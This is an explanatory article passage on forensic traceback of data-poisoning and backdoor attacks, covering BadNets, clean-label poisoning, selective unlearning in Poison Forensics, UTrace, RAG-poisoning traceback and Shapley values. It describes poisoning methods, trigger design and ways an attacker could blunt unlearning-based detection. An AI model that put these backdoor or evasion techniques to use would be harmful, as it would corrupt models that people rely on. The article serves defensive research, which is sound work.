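# Tracing poisoning attacks to training data with selective unlearning and Shapley values

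## What does it mean to trace an attack back to training data?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In traceback, an investigator starts from one observed instance of misbehaviour and works back to the training examples that caused it, or to the contributors, the people and organisations that supplied them. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to neural networks from digital forensics, in which investigators reconstruct an intrusion from the logs it left behind. Techniques for traceback include selective unlearning, which makes a model forget groups of examples, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit or blame among the members of a group.

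### How poisoning works

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in an image and returns a probability for each class it knows. Training sets the parameters: given $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the training algorithm looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the total error smallest,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

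where $F_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's prediction and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. In practice the algorithm only approximates the minimum, through many small adjustments. The feature of this sum that an attacker exploits is that every example enters it on the same terms. Nothing in the formula records who supplied an image or whether its label is honest.

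The standard illustration comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings), pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs, and labelled those copies as speed limits. The trained classifier classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. This is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's intended output. On clean signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier trained without the altered images. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labelled a photograph of it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

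The yellow square is the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. The classifier shows almost nothing wrong when tested on ordinary photographs, since none of the photographs carries the sticker. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a firm hired to do the training, which could tamper with the training procedure as well as the data. Researchers who study traceback usually assume a weaker attacker. Shan and colleagues assume one who controls at most half of the training data and has no control over the training itself.

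A person who looked through the poisoned collection would find stop signs marked as speed limits. That makes the attack "dirty-label", in the usual terminology, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) sets out: a dirty-label attacker replaces the original label with the target label, and a clean-label attacker leaves the true label in place. It may seem odd that correctly labelled data could do any harm. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how. They picked one photograph $t$ that they wanted the classifier to get wrong, and an ordinary image $b$ from the class they wanted it to land in. Then they searched for a poisoned image

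$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation of an image, just before the final layer. The second term keeps $p$ looking like $b$ to a human eye, so an honest labeller gives it $b$'s label. The first term puts $p$ next to $t$ inside the network. When training moves the boundary between the classes to get $p$ right, $t$ tends to go with it.

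When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, one such image was enough in all 1,099 trials on a dog-versus-fish task. They point out that this setting favored the attacker, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it was bound to fit them all. When they trained all the layers of a small network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

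Their attack also has no trigger. It targets one chosen, unmodified photograph, whereas the yellow square works on stop signs in general. Whether an attack uses a trigger is independent of whether it uses wrong labels. Clean-label backdoors exist, for instance against malware detectors, and an attacker who controls the labels can target a single input by inserting copies of it with the wrong label. A trigger gives the investigator a clue, because the yellow square on a photographed stop sign also appears in the poisoned examples, while the photograph in a triggerless attack looks like any other.

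Cruder attacks degrade a model's overall performance, and ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals them, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult outside the laboratory, since the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists documented cases. Three systems that kept learning from data sent by the public were attacked this way: Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted doctored variants of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family.

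### The traceback problem

Let $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ be the training data, where each $z_i$ is an image and its label, and let $F$ be the model trained on $D$. An attack event is a pair $(x_a, y_a)$ of an observed input and the wrong output the model gave for it. In the running example, $x_a$ is the photograph of the stickered stop sign and $y_a$ is "speed limit". The traceback problem is to find the subset $P \subseteq D$ of poisoned examples responsible for $F(x_a) = y_a$. If two attackers have independently poisoned the same model, $P$ should include only the examples responsible for this event.

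Shan and colleagues assume the investigator has the model and its parameters, the training procedure, all the training data, and the exact input and output of the attack event. The investigator does not know what kind of attack took place or how many examples the attacker poisoned, and has no other attack events to compare. The investigation does not need to be fast, because the damage is already done.

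Later work assumes the investigator lacks some of these resources. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that complete programmers' code. The investigator has the fine-tuning data and a user's report of one malicious completion, but no gradients (records of how each example changed the parameters), because they would be too expensive for a provider of large models to store. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) considers contributors, in healthcare for instance, who train a joint model under encryption without showing one another their data. A contributor may have left or deleted the data by the time of the attack, so the investigator works from records kept during training. The investigator has to produce a list of contributors, since scores for individual examples could leak private information.

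An event can have causes other than poisoning. A model can make an ordinary error, or someone can doctor the input after training, which is called an evasion attack. Gao and colleagues consider only events caused by poisoning, whereas Rose and colleagues require a traceback service to recognise ordinary errors too. Shan and colleagues concentrate on poisoning but also tested their tool on 100 events for each pairing of four evasion attacks with five datasets, and on 100 ordinary errors per task. The tool attributed none of them to poisoning. They have no comparable answer to a "false flag", an event that an attacker crafts so that the evidence points to an innocent contributor, and they advise having a human confirm the finding before anyone acts on it. Gao and colleagues and Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports the event is honest. Finding the responsible examples identifies the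 guilty party only if the model's owner kept trustworthy records of where each example came from.

An example might be called "responsible" for an attack because someone poisoned it or because training on it helped cause the event, and some poisoned examples have little effect. In an attack that used real eyeglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition model, Shan and colleagues' tool missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. When they removed the missed photographs and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed an equal number of poisoned photographs at random. The tool had therefore mostly missed photographs that contributed little to the attack. Missing them hardly matters for repairing the model, but it does matter for identifying everyone who took part, including contributors whose poison failed to work.

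### How traceback differs from filtering

The more familiar defence is to filter suspicious examples out of the data before training. Because a filter doesn't rely on an attack event, it must pick out odd examples without any information about the attacker's goal. Oddity is a poor guide, because a sticker on a stop sign might be ordinary vandalism, which a traffic-sign dataset should include. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. It also cites a result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Filtering also can't stop an attacker who breaks into the server after the filter has run.

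A filter for poisoned data can also be run after an attack to trace its source. Shan and colleagues tested this with Spectral Signature, which flags outliers in the model's internal representations. Against the yellow square attack on small images, 95.3% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found 92.4% of the poisoned ones. Those figures fell to 43.2% and 67.4% against the eyeglasses attack, and to 2.1% and 15.1% against a clean-label backdoor in a malware detector. These results come from a team that proposed a competing method, but NIST also describes this filter as ineffective against clean-label malware backdoors.

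Most of the evidence about traceback rests on two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and a tool flags 120 images, of which 90 are poisoned and 30 are clean. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%.

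Those 30 mistakes do little harm in a filter, because the trainer loses only 0.3% of the data and will probably never notice. In traceback, if the 30 came from different contributors, the tool has put 30 innocent parties under suspicion. Rose and colleagues cite legal consequences for data owners as the reason to keep false accusations rare. Low recall is also harmful, because it leaves some members of a coordinated group unidentified.

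High precision is hard to reach because poison is rare, and a low rate of false alarms can make a tool look more precise than it is. Gao and colleagues place 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in most of their tests. A tool that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean files would flag 100 files in all, 80 of them clean, so its precision would be 20%.

### Why single examples are hard to blame

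The most direct way to find out whether an example caused something is to take it away and see. The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in the model's behaviour when the investigator removes that example and retrains on the rest. In the form that Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give it, applied to an attack event, it is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_i) = L(F_{D \setminus z_i}(x_a), y_a) - L(F_D(x_a), y_a),$$

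where $F_{D \setminus z_i}$ is the model that results from training without $z_i$. The loss here measures distance from the attacker's output, so a positive value means that the attack works less well without $z_i$, which counts against $z_i$. The same definition serves for a group $S$ if one removes all of $S$ at once.

Computing each example's effect takes $n+1$ trainings, or 8,613 for the traffic signs. In practice it takes more, because two trainings on identical data give somewhat different models, and the investigator has to average over repeated runs to separate the effect of one image from chance. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many runs.

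A bigger problem than the computation required is that leave-one-out can miss the effect of a group of images. Suppose the attacker planted 100 images of stickered stop signs, and any 60 of them would have been enough to teach the backdoor. If we remove one image, the classifier still learns from the other 99 to read the stickered sign as a speed limit. Each image's leave-one-out effect is therefore close to zero, and so is the sum of all 100 effects, although removing all the images together would end the attack. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the effect of a coherent group is often larger than the sum of its members' effects.

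Many practical methods assume that removing a set of training examples changes the model by roughly the sum of the leave-one-out effects, which are the changes from removing each example alone. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, states this assumption explicitly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) objects that such sums ignore interactions between examples, and *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) makes a similar objection to leave-one-out methods in general.

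There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Shan and colleagues tried to trace a yellow-square attack with influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining, and got less than 69% precision and recall. On a collection of 1.28 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attributed the poor accuracy to poisoning being a group effect. That is plausible, but influence functions are also known to be inaccurate in deep networks, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

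If groups of examples do the damage, an investigator can't test every possible group, because a collection of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets. For the 8,612 traffic signs, that number has 2,593 digits. Even if the investigator knew that exactly ten images were poisoned, there would still be about $6 \times 10^{32}$ groups of ten to try, each requiring its own retraining.

Selective unlearning replaces the retraining with an operation that takes less compute, and it tests only a few large groups of training data. The investigator adjusts the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had been trained without a chosen group, then shows it the stickered stop sign again and checks whether it still gives the wrong answer.

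An example's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the attacker's success over all the orders in which the examples could be added to the training set. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes this approach as treating training as a cooperative game. Computing the values exactly for $n$ examples would take $2^n$ trainings, so investigators generally have to estimate them.

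## How does selective unlearning isolate the poisoned examples?

Selective unlearning finds poisoned examples by elimination. Shan and colleagues introduced the method in *Poison Forensics*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. They looked for large groups of training examples that the attack did not need, ruled those groups out, and flagged the rest as poisoned, without trying to measure how much each example contributed to the attack. Their results describe the models and attacks of that time.

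Clearing a group requires only a yes-or-no answer, which is much easier to compute than the size of one example's contribution. Testing groups also avoids the weakness of leave-one-out effects, because the attack fails when the model forgets a group that contains all the stickered stop signs. The method therefore depends on grouping the poisoned examples together before anyone knows which examples are poisoned.

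The investigator represents each training example by its estimated effect on the model and splits the examples into two clusters. The investigator then makes the model unlearn one cluster and replays the attack event. If the attack works at least as well as before, the cluster is benign and the investigator discards it. The investigator then splits the remaining examples and repeats the test, stopping when unlearning either cluster would weaken the attack.

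### Representing examples by gradients

Two photographs that look alike can have very different effects on training, so grouping examples by appearance would not help. Shan and colleagues group them by an estimate of how the model's parameters would change if the model had never learned from the example. Since retraining without each example is impractical, they use a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. The representation of an example with input $x$ is

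$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(F(x), \mathrm{NULL}),$$

where $F$ is the trained model, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of its final layer only, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a desired answer. The desired answer here, NULL, means "no knowledge learned": an output that gives every class the same probability. For the three classes of traffic sign it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The gradient describes how the final layer would have to change for the model to become ignorant about $x$.

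For an ordinary final layer the gradient has a simple form. Such a layer multiplies the network's internal representation $h(x)$ by a matrix of weights and turns the results into probabilities $p(x)$. The gradient with respect to the weights is then

$$(p(x) - u)\, h(x)^{\top},$$

where $u$ is the uniform output. Consider a stickered stop sign that the attacker labelled as a speed limit. The trained classifier is nearly certain that it is a speed limit, so with the classes in the order stop, speed limit, warning, the first factor is about (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). For an honest stop sign it is about (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so the two images end up far apart although they differ only by a yellow square. An honest speed-limit sign has the same first factor as the poisoned image, but its $h(x)$ is different because it has neither the sticker nor the octagon. The example's label appears nowhere in the formula.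 It matters only through what the model learned from it.

For the largest models, Shan and colleagues computed the gradient for a random 1% of the final layer's weights. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, precision stayed around 99% and recall around 98% whether they kept 0.1% or 5% of the weights. They chose this representation by intuition and left open whether another would work better.

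### Splitting the suspects

The investigator then divides the gradients into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. Shan and colleagues used a variant that works on small batches, so several computers can share the job.

The first split can leave poisoned and innocent examples mixed in one cluster, as long as the other cluster is entirely innocent, because the next round divides only the mixture. How quickly this works depends on how tightly the poisoned examples bunch together. Shan and colleagues measured this for the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images in ten classes. On a normalised scale, the average poisoned image lay 0.19 from the centre of the poisoned images and 0.65 from the centre of the innocent ones. For the attack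 that used real eyeglasses as a trigger, the distances were 0.39 and 0.62, presumably because photographs of people wearing glasses vary more than copies of one pasted square.

Tracing the yellow-square attack took 3.2 rounds on average, and tracing the eyeglasses attack took 4.0. Tracing an attack on CIFAR-10 that used correctly labelled poison took 10.7, because the poisoned images lay in the gaps between clusters of innocent ones.

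### Making the model forget a cluster

To examine a cluster $D_1$, the investigator would ideally compare the model $F$ with a model $F^-$ trained from scratch on everything except $D_1$, but retraining every round takes too much computation. Researchers had already developed unlearning methods for people who invoke privacy laws to have their data removed. Those methods are designed to provide a provable guarantee, also take a lot of computation, and get worse as the number of examples to forget grows, which is a problem here because a cluster may hold half the training data.

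Shan and colleagues settled for an approximation, which they call functional unlearning. They fine-tune the existing model, meaning that they continue its training for a while with a new objective:

$$\min_\theta \left( \sum_{(x,y) \in D_1} \ell(F_\theta(x), \mathrm{NULL}) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus D_1} \ell(F_\theta(x), y) \right).$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the model's parameters. The first sum pushes the model towards equal class probabilities on every example in the cluster. The second sum keeps it accurate on all the others, including any that are poisoned. $D$ is always the original training set, so examples that the investigator cleared in earlier rounds stay in the second sum with their own labels. The investigator therefore tests each cluster against the complete model.

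In *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, the notes to the published code, Shan advises keeping the original training settings, and reducing the learning rate or capping the gradients if the fine-tuning becomes unstable. The code supports only the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10, one of the nine experiments in the paper.

### The test of innocence

After the fine-tuning, the investigator shows the new model the attack event $(x_a, y_a)$ and compares losses. The cluster counts as innocent if

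$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \;\geq\; \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a).$$

A loss that stays the same or falls means that the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as it was before, so the attack did not need the cluster. A loss that rises means that the model lost something the attack relied on. (The sentence that introduces the inequality in the paper has the direction reversed, but the inequality fits the measured losses.)

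For the yellow square on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attack event was 0.09 before any forgetting. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, so the model had about 91% confidence in the attacker's output. The loss was 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster, or 98% confidence, and 6.91 after it forgot the poisoned cluster, or about 0.1%. This gap is so wide that the investigator hardly needs a finely tuned threshold. The pattern was the same for the correctly labelled poison on CIFAR-10, where the loss fell from 0.61 to 0.39 when the model forgot innocent data and rose from 0.61 to 8.81 when it forgot poison.

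The attack gets stronger when the model unlearns innocent data because the poisoned examples then have more relative influence on the parameters. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, unlearning 22,500 innocent ones raises the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 18%.

Shan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the innocent share of the training data and $\alpha^-$ the innocent share after the removal of $D_1$. Let $L_b$ and $L_p$ be a model's average loss on innocent and on poisoned inputs. A perfect learner picks the $F$ that minimises $\alpha L_b + (1-\alpha) L_p$, and after the removal it picks the $F^-$ that minimises the same expression with $\alpha^-$ in place of $\alpha$. Each model does at least as well as the other on its own objective, which gives two inequalities. Multiplying the one for $F$ by $\alpha^-$ and the one for $F^-$ by $\alpha$, and then adding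 them, cancels the terms in $L_b$ and leaves

$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)\,\big(L_p(F) - L_p(F^-)\big) \geq 0.$$

If the attack's loss fell, the second factor is positive, so $\alpha^-$ cannot be larger than $\alpha$, and the proportion of poison in the remaining data is at least as high as before. If the loss is unchanged, the second factor is zero and we can't conclude anything about how $\alpha^-$ compares with $\alpha$, although the test still counts this case as innocent.

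This guarantee is weaker than the word "innocent" suggests. Suppose again that 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and that a cluster of 20,000 contains 1,000 of them. The cluster is 5% poisoned and the remaining 30,000 images are 13% poisoned. Removing the cluster could therefore make the attack stronger, in which case the method would clear the whole cluster, including a fifth of the poisoned images. Shan and colleagues report that in their experiments the cluster they cleared always contained only innocent data. That can't be strictly true. Every example starts as a suspect, so the method can miss a poisoned one only by clearing it, and its recall was below 100%. But it cleared few poisoned examples. Its accuracy seems to come mostly from the clustering, which produces two nearly pure clusters, and the test then identifies which one is innocent.

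The theorem also makes assumptions that a real investigation does not meet. A second version covers models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making many small adjustments, but it requires a convex loss (one where training cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best), which deep networks do not have. Both versions concern the average loss over all the attacker's inputs, whereas the investigator has only one event. Evan Rose, later first author of *UTrace*, noted in seminar slides on the paper that one event represents the others well in the yellow-square attack but may not in more sophisticated attacks.

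### When to stop

The procedure ends when neither cluster passes. If that happens in the first round, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning did not cause the event. An ordinary error, or an input that someone altered after training, depends on fine details of what the model learned from all its data, so unlearning either cluster should disrupt it. If the procedure ends in a later round, it flags the remaining suspects as poisoned.

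The method stops at the right point only if unlearning part of the poison weakens the attack. Suppose the remaining candidates are the 100 stickered stop signs, and k-means divides them into two groups of 50. If the backdoor works just as well with 50, the method wrongly marks the first group as clean. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites an experiment with this kind of redundancy, in which a simple backdoor survived retraining without a random half of the poisoned data. The test can still detect some partial weakening because it responds to any rise in the loss, and the model's confidence in the attacker's output can fall well before the output changes. But the method is much less reliable when several contributors each supply part of the poison and the investigator tests them one at a time.

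### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on five datasets, in nine combinations, and averaged the results for each combination over 1,000 attack events. Three of the attacks change labels: the yellow square, the eyeglasses, and a backdoor whose trigger the attacker optimises to make it more effective. In all three, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data by default. They tested the optimised trigger on VGGFace, which contains 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and the eyeglasses on a set of 762 photographs of ten people.

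The other three attacks keep the true labels and use less poison. The malware backdoor uses a trigger of 128 features that mark a program as harmless, and it poisons 1% of EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 program files. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew target one chosen photograph without a trigger. Bullseye Polytope surrounds that photograph with poisoned images in the network's internal representation, and it works well only if the attacker knows the pretrained network that the victim builds on. Witches' Brew alters the poisoned images so that their gradients line up with the gradient of the chosen photograph, which lets it work on a network trained from scratch.

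For comparison, Shan and colleagues ran four existing defences as traceback tools. Against backdoors they used Neural Cleanse and Spectral Signature, the outlier filter described earlier. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the model, and the investigator can then look for training examples that activate the network in a similar way. The results below give precision, then recall, in percent.

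| Backdoor and dataset | Share poisoned | Poison Forensics | Spectral Signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5 / 98.9 | 95.3 / 92.4 | 98.7 / 96.6 |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1 / 99.1 | 96.0 / 93.7 | 91.1 / 97.2 |
| Optimised trigger, VGGFace | 10% | 99.8 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 89.8 | 94.8 / 97.4 |
| Eyeglasses, faces | 10% | 99.5 / 97.1 | 43.2 / 67.4 | 0 / 0 |
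| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 1% | 99.2 / 98.2 | 2.1 / 15.1 | 0 / 0 |

Unlearning does only slightly better than Neural Cleanse on the yellow square in CIFAR-10. Its advantage is larger on the eyeglasses and the malware features, where Neural Cleanse failed to reconstruct any trigger. Unlearning doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like or whether one exists.

The baselines for the triggerless attacks were two anomaly detectors that work on the network's internal features. One, Deep k-NN, compares each image with its nearest neighbours, and the other flags outliers by distance.

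| Triggerless attack and dataset | Share poisoned | Poison Forensics | Deep k-NN | Distance outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4 / 96.8 | 36.1 / 74.3 | 34.5 / 78.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3 / 97.4 | 57.9 / 79.6 | 53.4 / 72.4 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7 / 96.8 | 49.3 / 53.9 | 52.1 / 42.8 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1 / 97.9 | 53.5 / 47.2 | 51.3 / 44.3 |

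Shan and colleagues describe the two detectors as about as good as random guessing, which is too harsh if the detectors searched the whole training set. When 0.01% of the data are poisoned, a random selection would have a precision of 0.01%, not 36%. Still, a tool that is wrong about half the images it flags is not reliable enough to justify accusing anyone.

In the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. At 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall, the method finds about 4,945 of them, misses 55 and wrongly flags 25 clean images. On VGGFace the precision is higher still, but the poisoned tenth of the dataset is some 262,000 photographs, so the method wrongly flags about 500 clean ones. The most impressive result is perhaps for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where only 0.01% of the images, or five in 50,000, are poisoned and the method usually finds all five.

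However, a careful label-changing attacker would poison far less than a tenth of the data. Rose and colleagues put the share needed for stealthy attacks below 1%. At higher shares, up to 50%, Shan and colleagues report precision above 95% and recall above 92%, but none of their label-changing attacks used less than 10%. When they tried to evade their own method, its performance fell by only a few percentage points. A traceback took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

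### Why some poison escaped

Precision was always above 98%, while recall went as low as 96.8%. Shan and colleagues argue that most of the missed examples contributed little to the attack. The eyeglasses attack directly supports this, since removing the missed photographs barely weakened the backdoor.

They found a similar pattern with Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 by varying how much the attacker could alter each poisoned image. With changes of at most 1% per pixel value, the attack succeeded only 29.2% of the time, presumably because many poisoned images failed to reach the position the attacker intended, and the method found 94.9% of the poison. With changes of up to 9%, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time and recall rose to 99.4%. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because larger alterations not only make poisoned images more effective but may also make them easier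 to tell apart from innocent images, and either would raise recall.

### Is fine-tuning really forgetting?

The objective rewards the model for giving equal probabilities on the forgotten cluster. A model trained without the cluster would instead most likely classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign. In the same seminar slides, Rose asked what the fastest way to produce equal probabilities would be. One answer is that the model keeps its sticker detector and only attaches a new response to it.

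*UTrace*, the method for contributors who train a joint model under encryption, comes with a simplified analysis of this problem. Assume that the trigger appears only in poisoned data, that there are $C$ classes, and that the model gives the attacker's output with probability $p$. According to Rose and colleagues, if the model forgets a share $s$ of the poison in the sense of the objective, the probability becomes

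$$p + s\left(\tfrac{1}{C} - p\right),$$

and if it forgets innocent data the probability stays at $p$. With ten classes and all the poison forgotten, the attacker's output ends up with a probability of 1/10 and a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

Shan and colleagues measured a loss of 6.91, which means their model had moved almost all its probability away from the attacker's output, presumably back to the correct class. This goes further than making the ten classes equally likely, and it looks more like genuine forgetting than the objective requires, though they do not report which class the model predicted instead.

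An attacker can also exploit this formula by keeping $p$ close to $1/C$, so that forgetting the poison barely changes the loss. With ten classes, a model that gives the attacker's output a probability of 15% and each of the others about 9% still gives the wrong answer, but complete forgetting raises the loss only from 1.9 to 2.3. Rose and colleagues produced this situation by adding random labels to the poisoned examples. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors, one of them malicious, and ranked the contributors by how much the attack weakened when the model forgot each one's data. On a scale where 1 means that the culprit always comes first, unlearning scored 1.0 against the plain yellow square and 0.65 against the noisy version. Their procedure involved no clustering, so 0.65 is not a measurement of *Poison Forensics* itself, but both procedures rely on the fine-tuning objective that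 causes the weakness.

### What later traceback methods changed

Later researchers also started from a single attack event, but most of them replaced some part of the procedure. Rose and colleagues describe Camel, a 2022 system for contributors who train under encryption. Camel makes the model forget each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the misclassification goes away, instead of using clustering. Clustering is poorly suited to encrypted data because each round would have to process the entire training set to avoid revealing which examples were still under suspicion.

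Their own method still uses gradients but does no unlearning. It compares the gradient of each training example with that of the attack event at several stages of training, then scores each contributor by the average similarity of its most similar examples. It therefore uses the attack event from the start, whereas Shan and colleagues cluster the examples without using it. With only one malicious contributor, neither method was clearly better. On the same scale from 0 to 1, both scored 1.0 on the yellow square. Gradient similarity scored higher on Witches' Brew (1.0 to 0.91), while unlearning scored higher on Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with correctly labelled poison (1.0 to 0.89).

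*Delta-Influence* uses unlearning to repair the model rather than to test which examples are responsible. It first uses an improved form of influence functions to trace one affected input to the responsible examples, then has the model unlearn them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, apply traceback to federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. They prove their method secure under a formal definition of poisoning, but leave open how it would handle a misclassified input crafted to mislead the investigation.

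*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies traceback to a setting with no training data to unlearn. The attacker plants false texts in a document collection that a language model searches before it answers, and the investigator uses another language model to identify them. Across three attacks and three datasets, this method was more than 97.4% accurate and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of the clean texts.

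### A 2026 method without unlearning

The latest variant, *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026), keeps the clustering but removes almost everything else, including fine-tuning and the replay of the attack event. It addresses triggerless attacks with correctly labelled poison. The method takes the training images in the class that the model wrongly assigned to the target photograph and represents each one by the network's features just before the final layer. It keeps the $k$ images closest to the target, splits them into two clusters with k-means, and identifies one cluster as poisoned based on its distance from the target. This requires little more than one pass of the images through the network.

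Abomakhleb and colleagues give conflicting rules for choosing which cluster to blame. They reason that an attack such as Bullseye Polytope pulls the poisoned images towards the target, so their formula selects the nearer cluster, but their step-by-step algorithm selects the farther one. The nearer cluster makes more sense given how the attack works, but a reader cannot tell which rule produced the results.

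Abomakhleb and colleagues report 99% precision and 95% recall with $k = 25$ on Bullseye Polytope and CIFAR-10, the only attack and dataset they tried. Shan and colleagues had reached 98.4% and 96.8% on the same pair in 2022, so the gain would be in simplicity rather than accuracy. The experiments are also hard to compare. Abomakhleb and colleagues say they poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data, against 0.01% in the earlier tests. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and a list of 25 neighbours can contain at most half a percent of those. The 95% recall must therefore refer to a smaller set, perhaps the poisoned images among the neighbours. Their poisoned model also classified only 36.7% of ordinary test images correctly, a collapse that an attack aimed at one photograph should not cause. The model that Shan and colleagues poisoned with the same attack classified 93% correctly.

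Recall also depends on $k$. In the detailed results, which do not quite match the headline figure, recall was at least 99% with 20 to 25 neighbours. It fell to 83% with 40 neighbours when the attacker could make large alterations. An investigator who doesn't know how many images are poisoned has no obvious way to choose $k$.

More seriously, Abomakhleb and colleagues lose the test for whether a cluster is innocent. Shan and colleagues clear a cluster if the attack survives without it, and if neither cluster can be cleared, they can conclude that the event was not poisoning. Abomakhleb and colleagues always end up with two clusters and blame one of them, so they would also flag images as poisoned when a model trained on clean data makes an ordinary mistake.

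## How does the Shapley value divide responsibility for an attack?

The Shapley value measures how much each training example contributed to an attack, whereas selective unlearning only separates the examples the attack needs from those it doesn't. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to work out what each player can expect to gain from a cooperative game. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applied it to training data, mainly to work out how much to pay the people who supply it. In one of Ghorbani and Zou's examples, 1,000 patients supply their medical histories to train a model that predicts heart disease, and the Shapley value is used to decide each patient's payment. An investigator can use the same calculation to divide responsibility for an attack among the training examples.

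### The formula

The calculation needs a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the training data. For an attack, $U(S)$ can be the probability that a model trained only on $S$ gives the attacker's output on the attack event. Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time, in random order, and training a new model after each addition. An example's marginal contribution is the change in $U$ when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders $\pi$:

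$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[U(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{z_i\}) - U(B_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of examples that come before $z_i$ in the order $\pi$.

Many orders put the same set $S$ in front of $z_i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the examples before it and $(n-1-|S|)!$ ways to arrange those after it. Counting each set once, with that weight, turns the average over orders into an average over subsets:

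$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z_i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z_i\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ has a total weight of $1/n$, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. The leave-one-out effect is the single term in which $S$ contains all the other examples, so its weight in the average is only $1/n$.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a third version of the Shapley value in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. A number $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of the other examples is then included in a set with probability $p$. The Shapley value of $z_i$ is its expected marginal contribution to that set. Investigators can therefore estimate the value by training on random subsets.

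### The axioms

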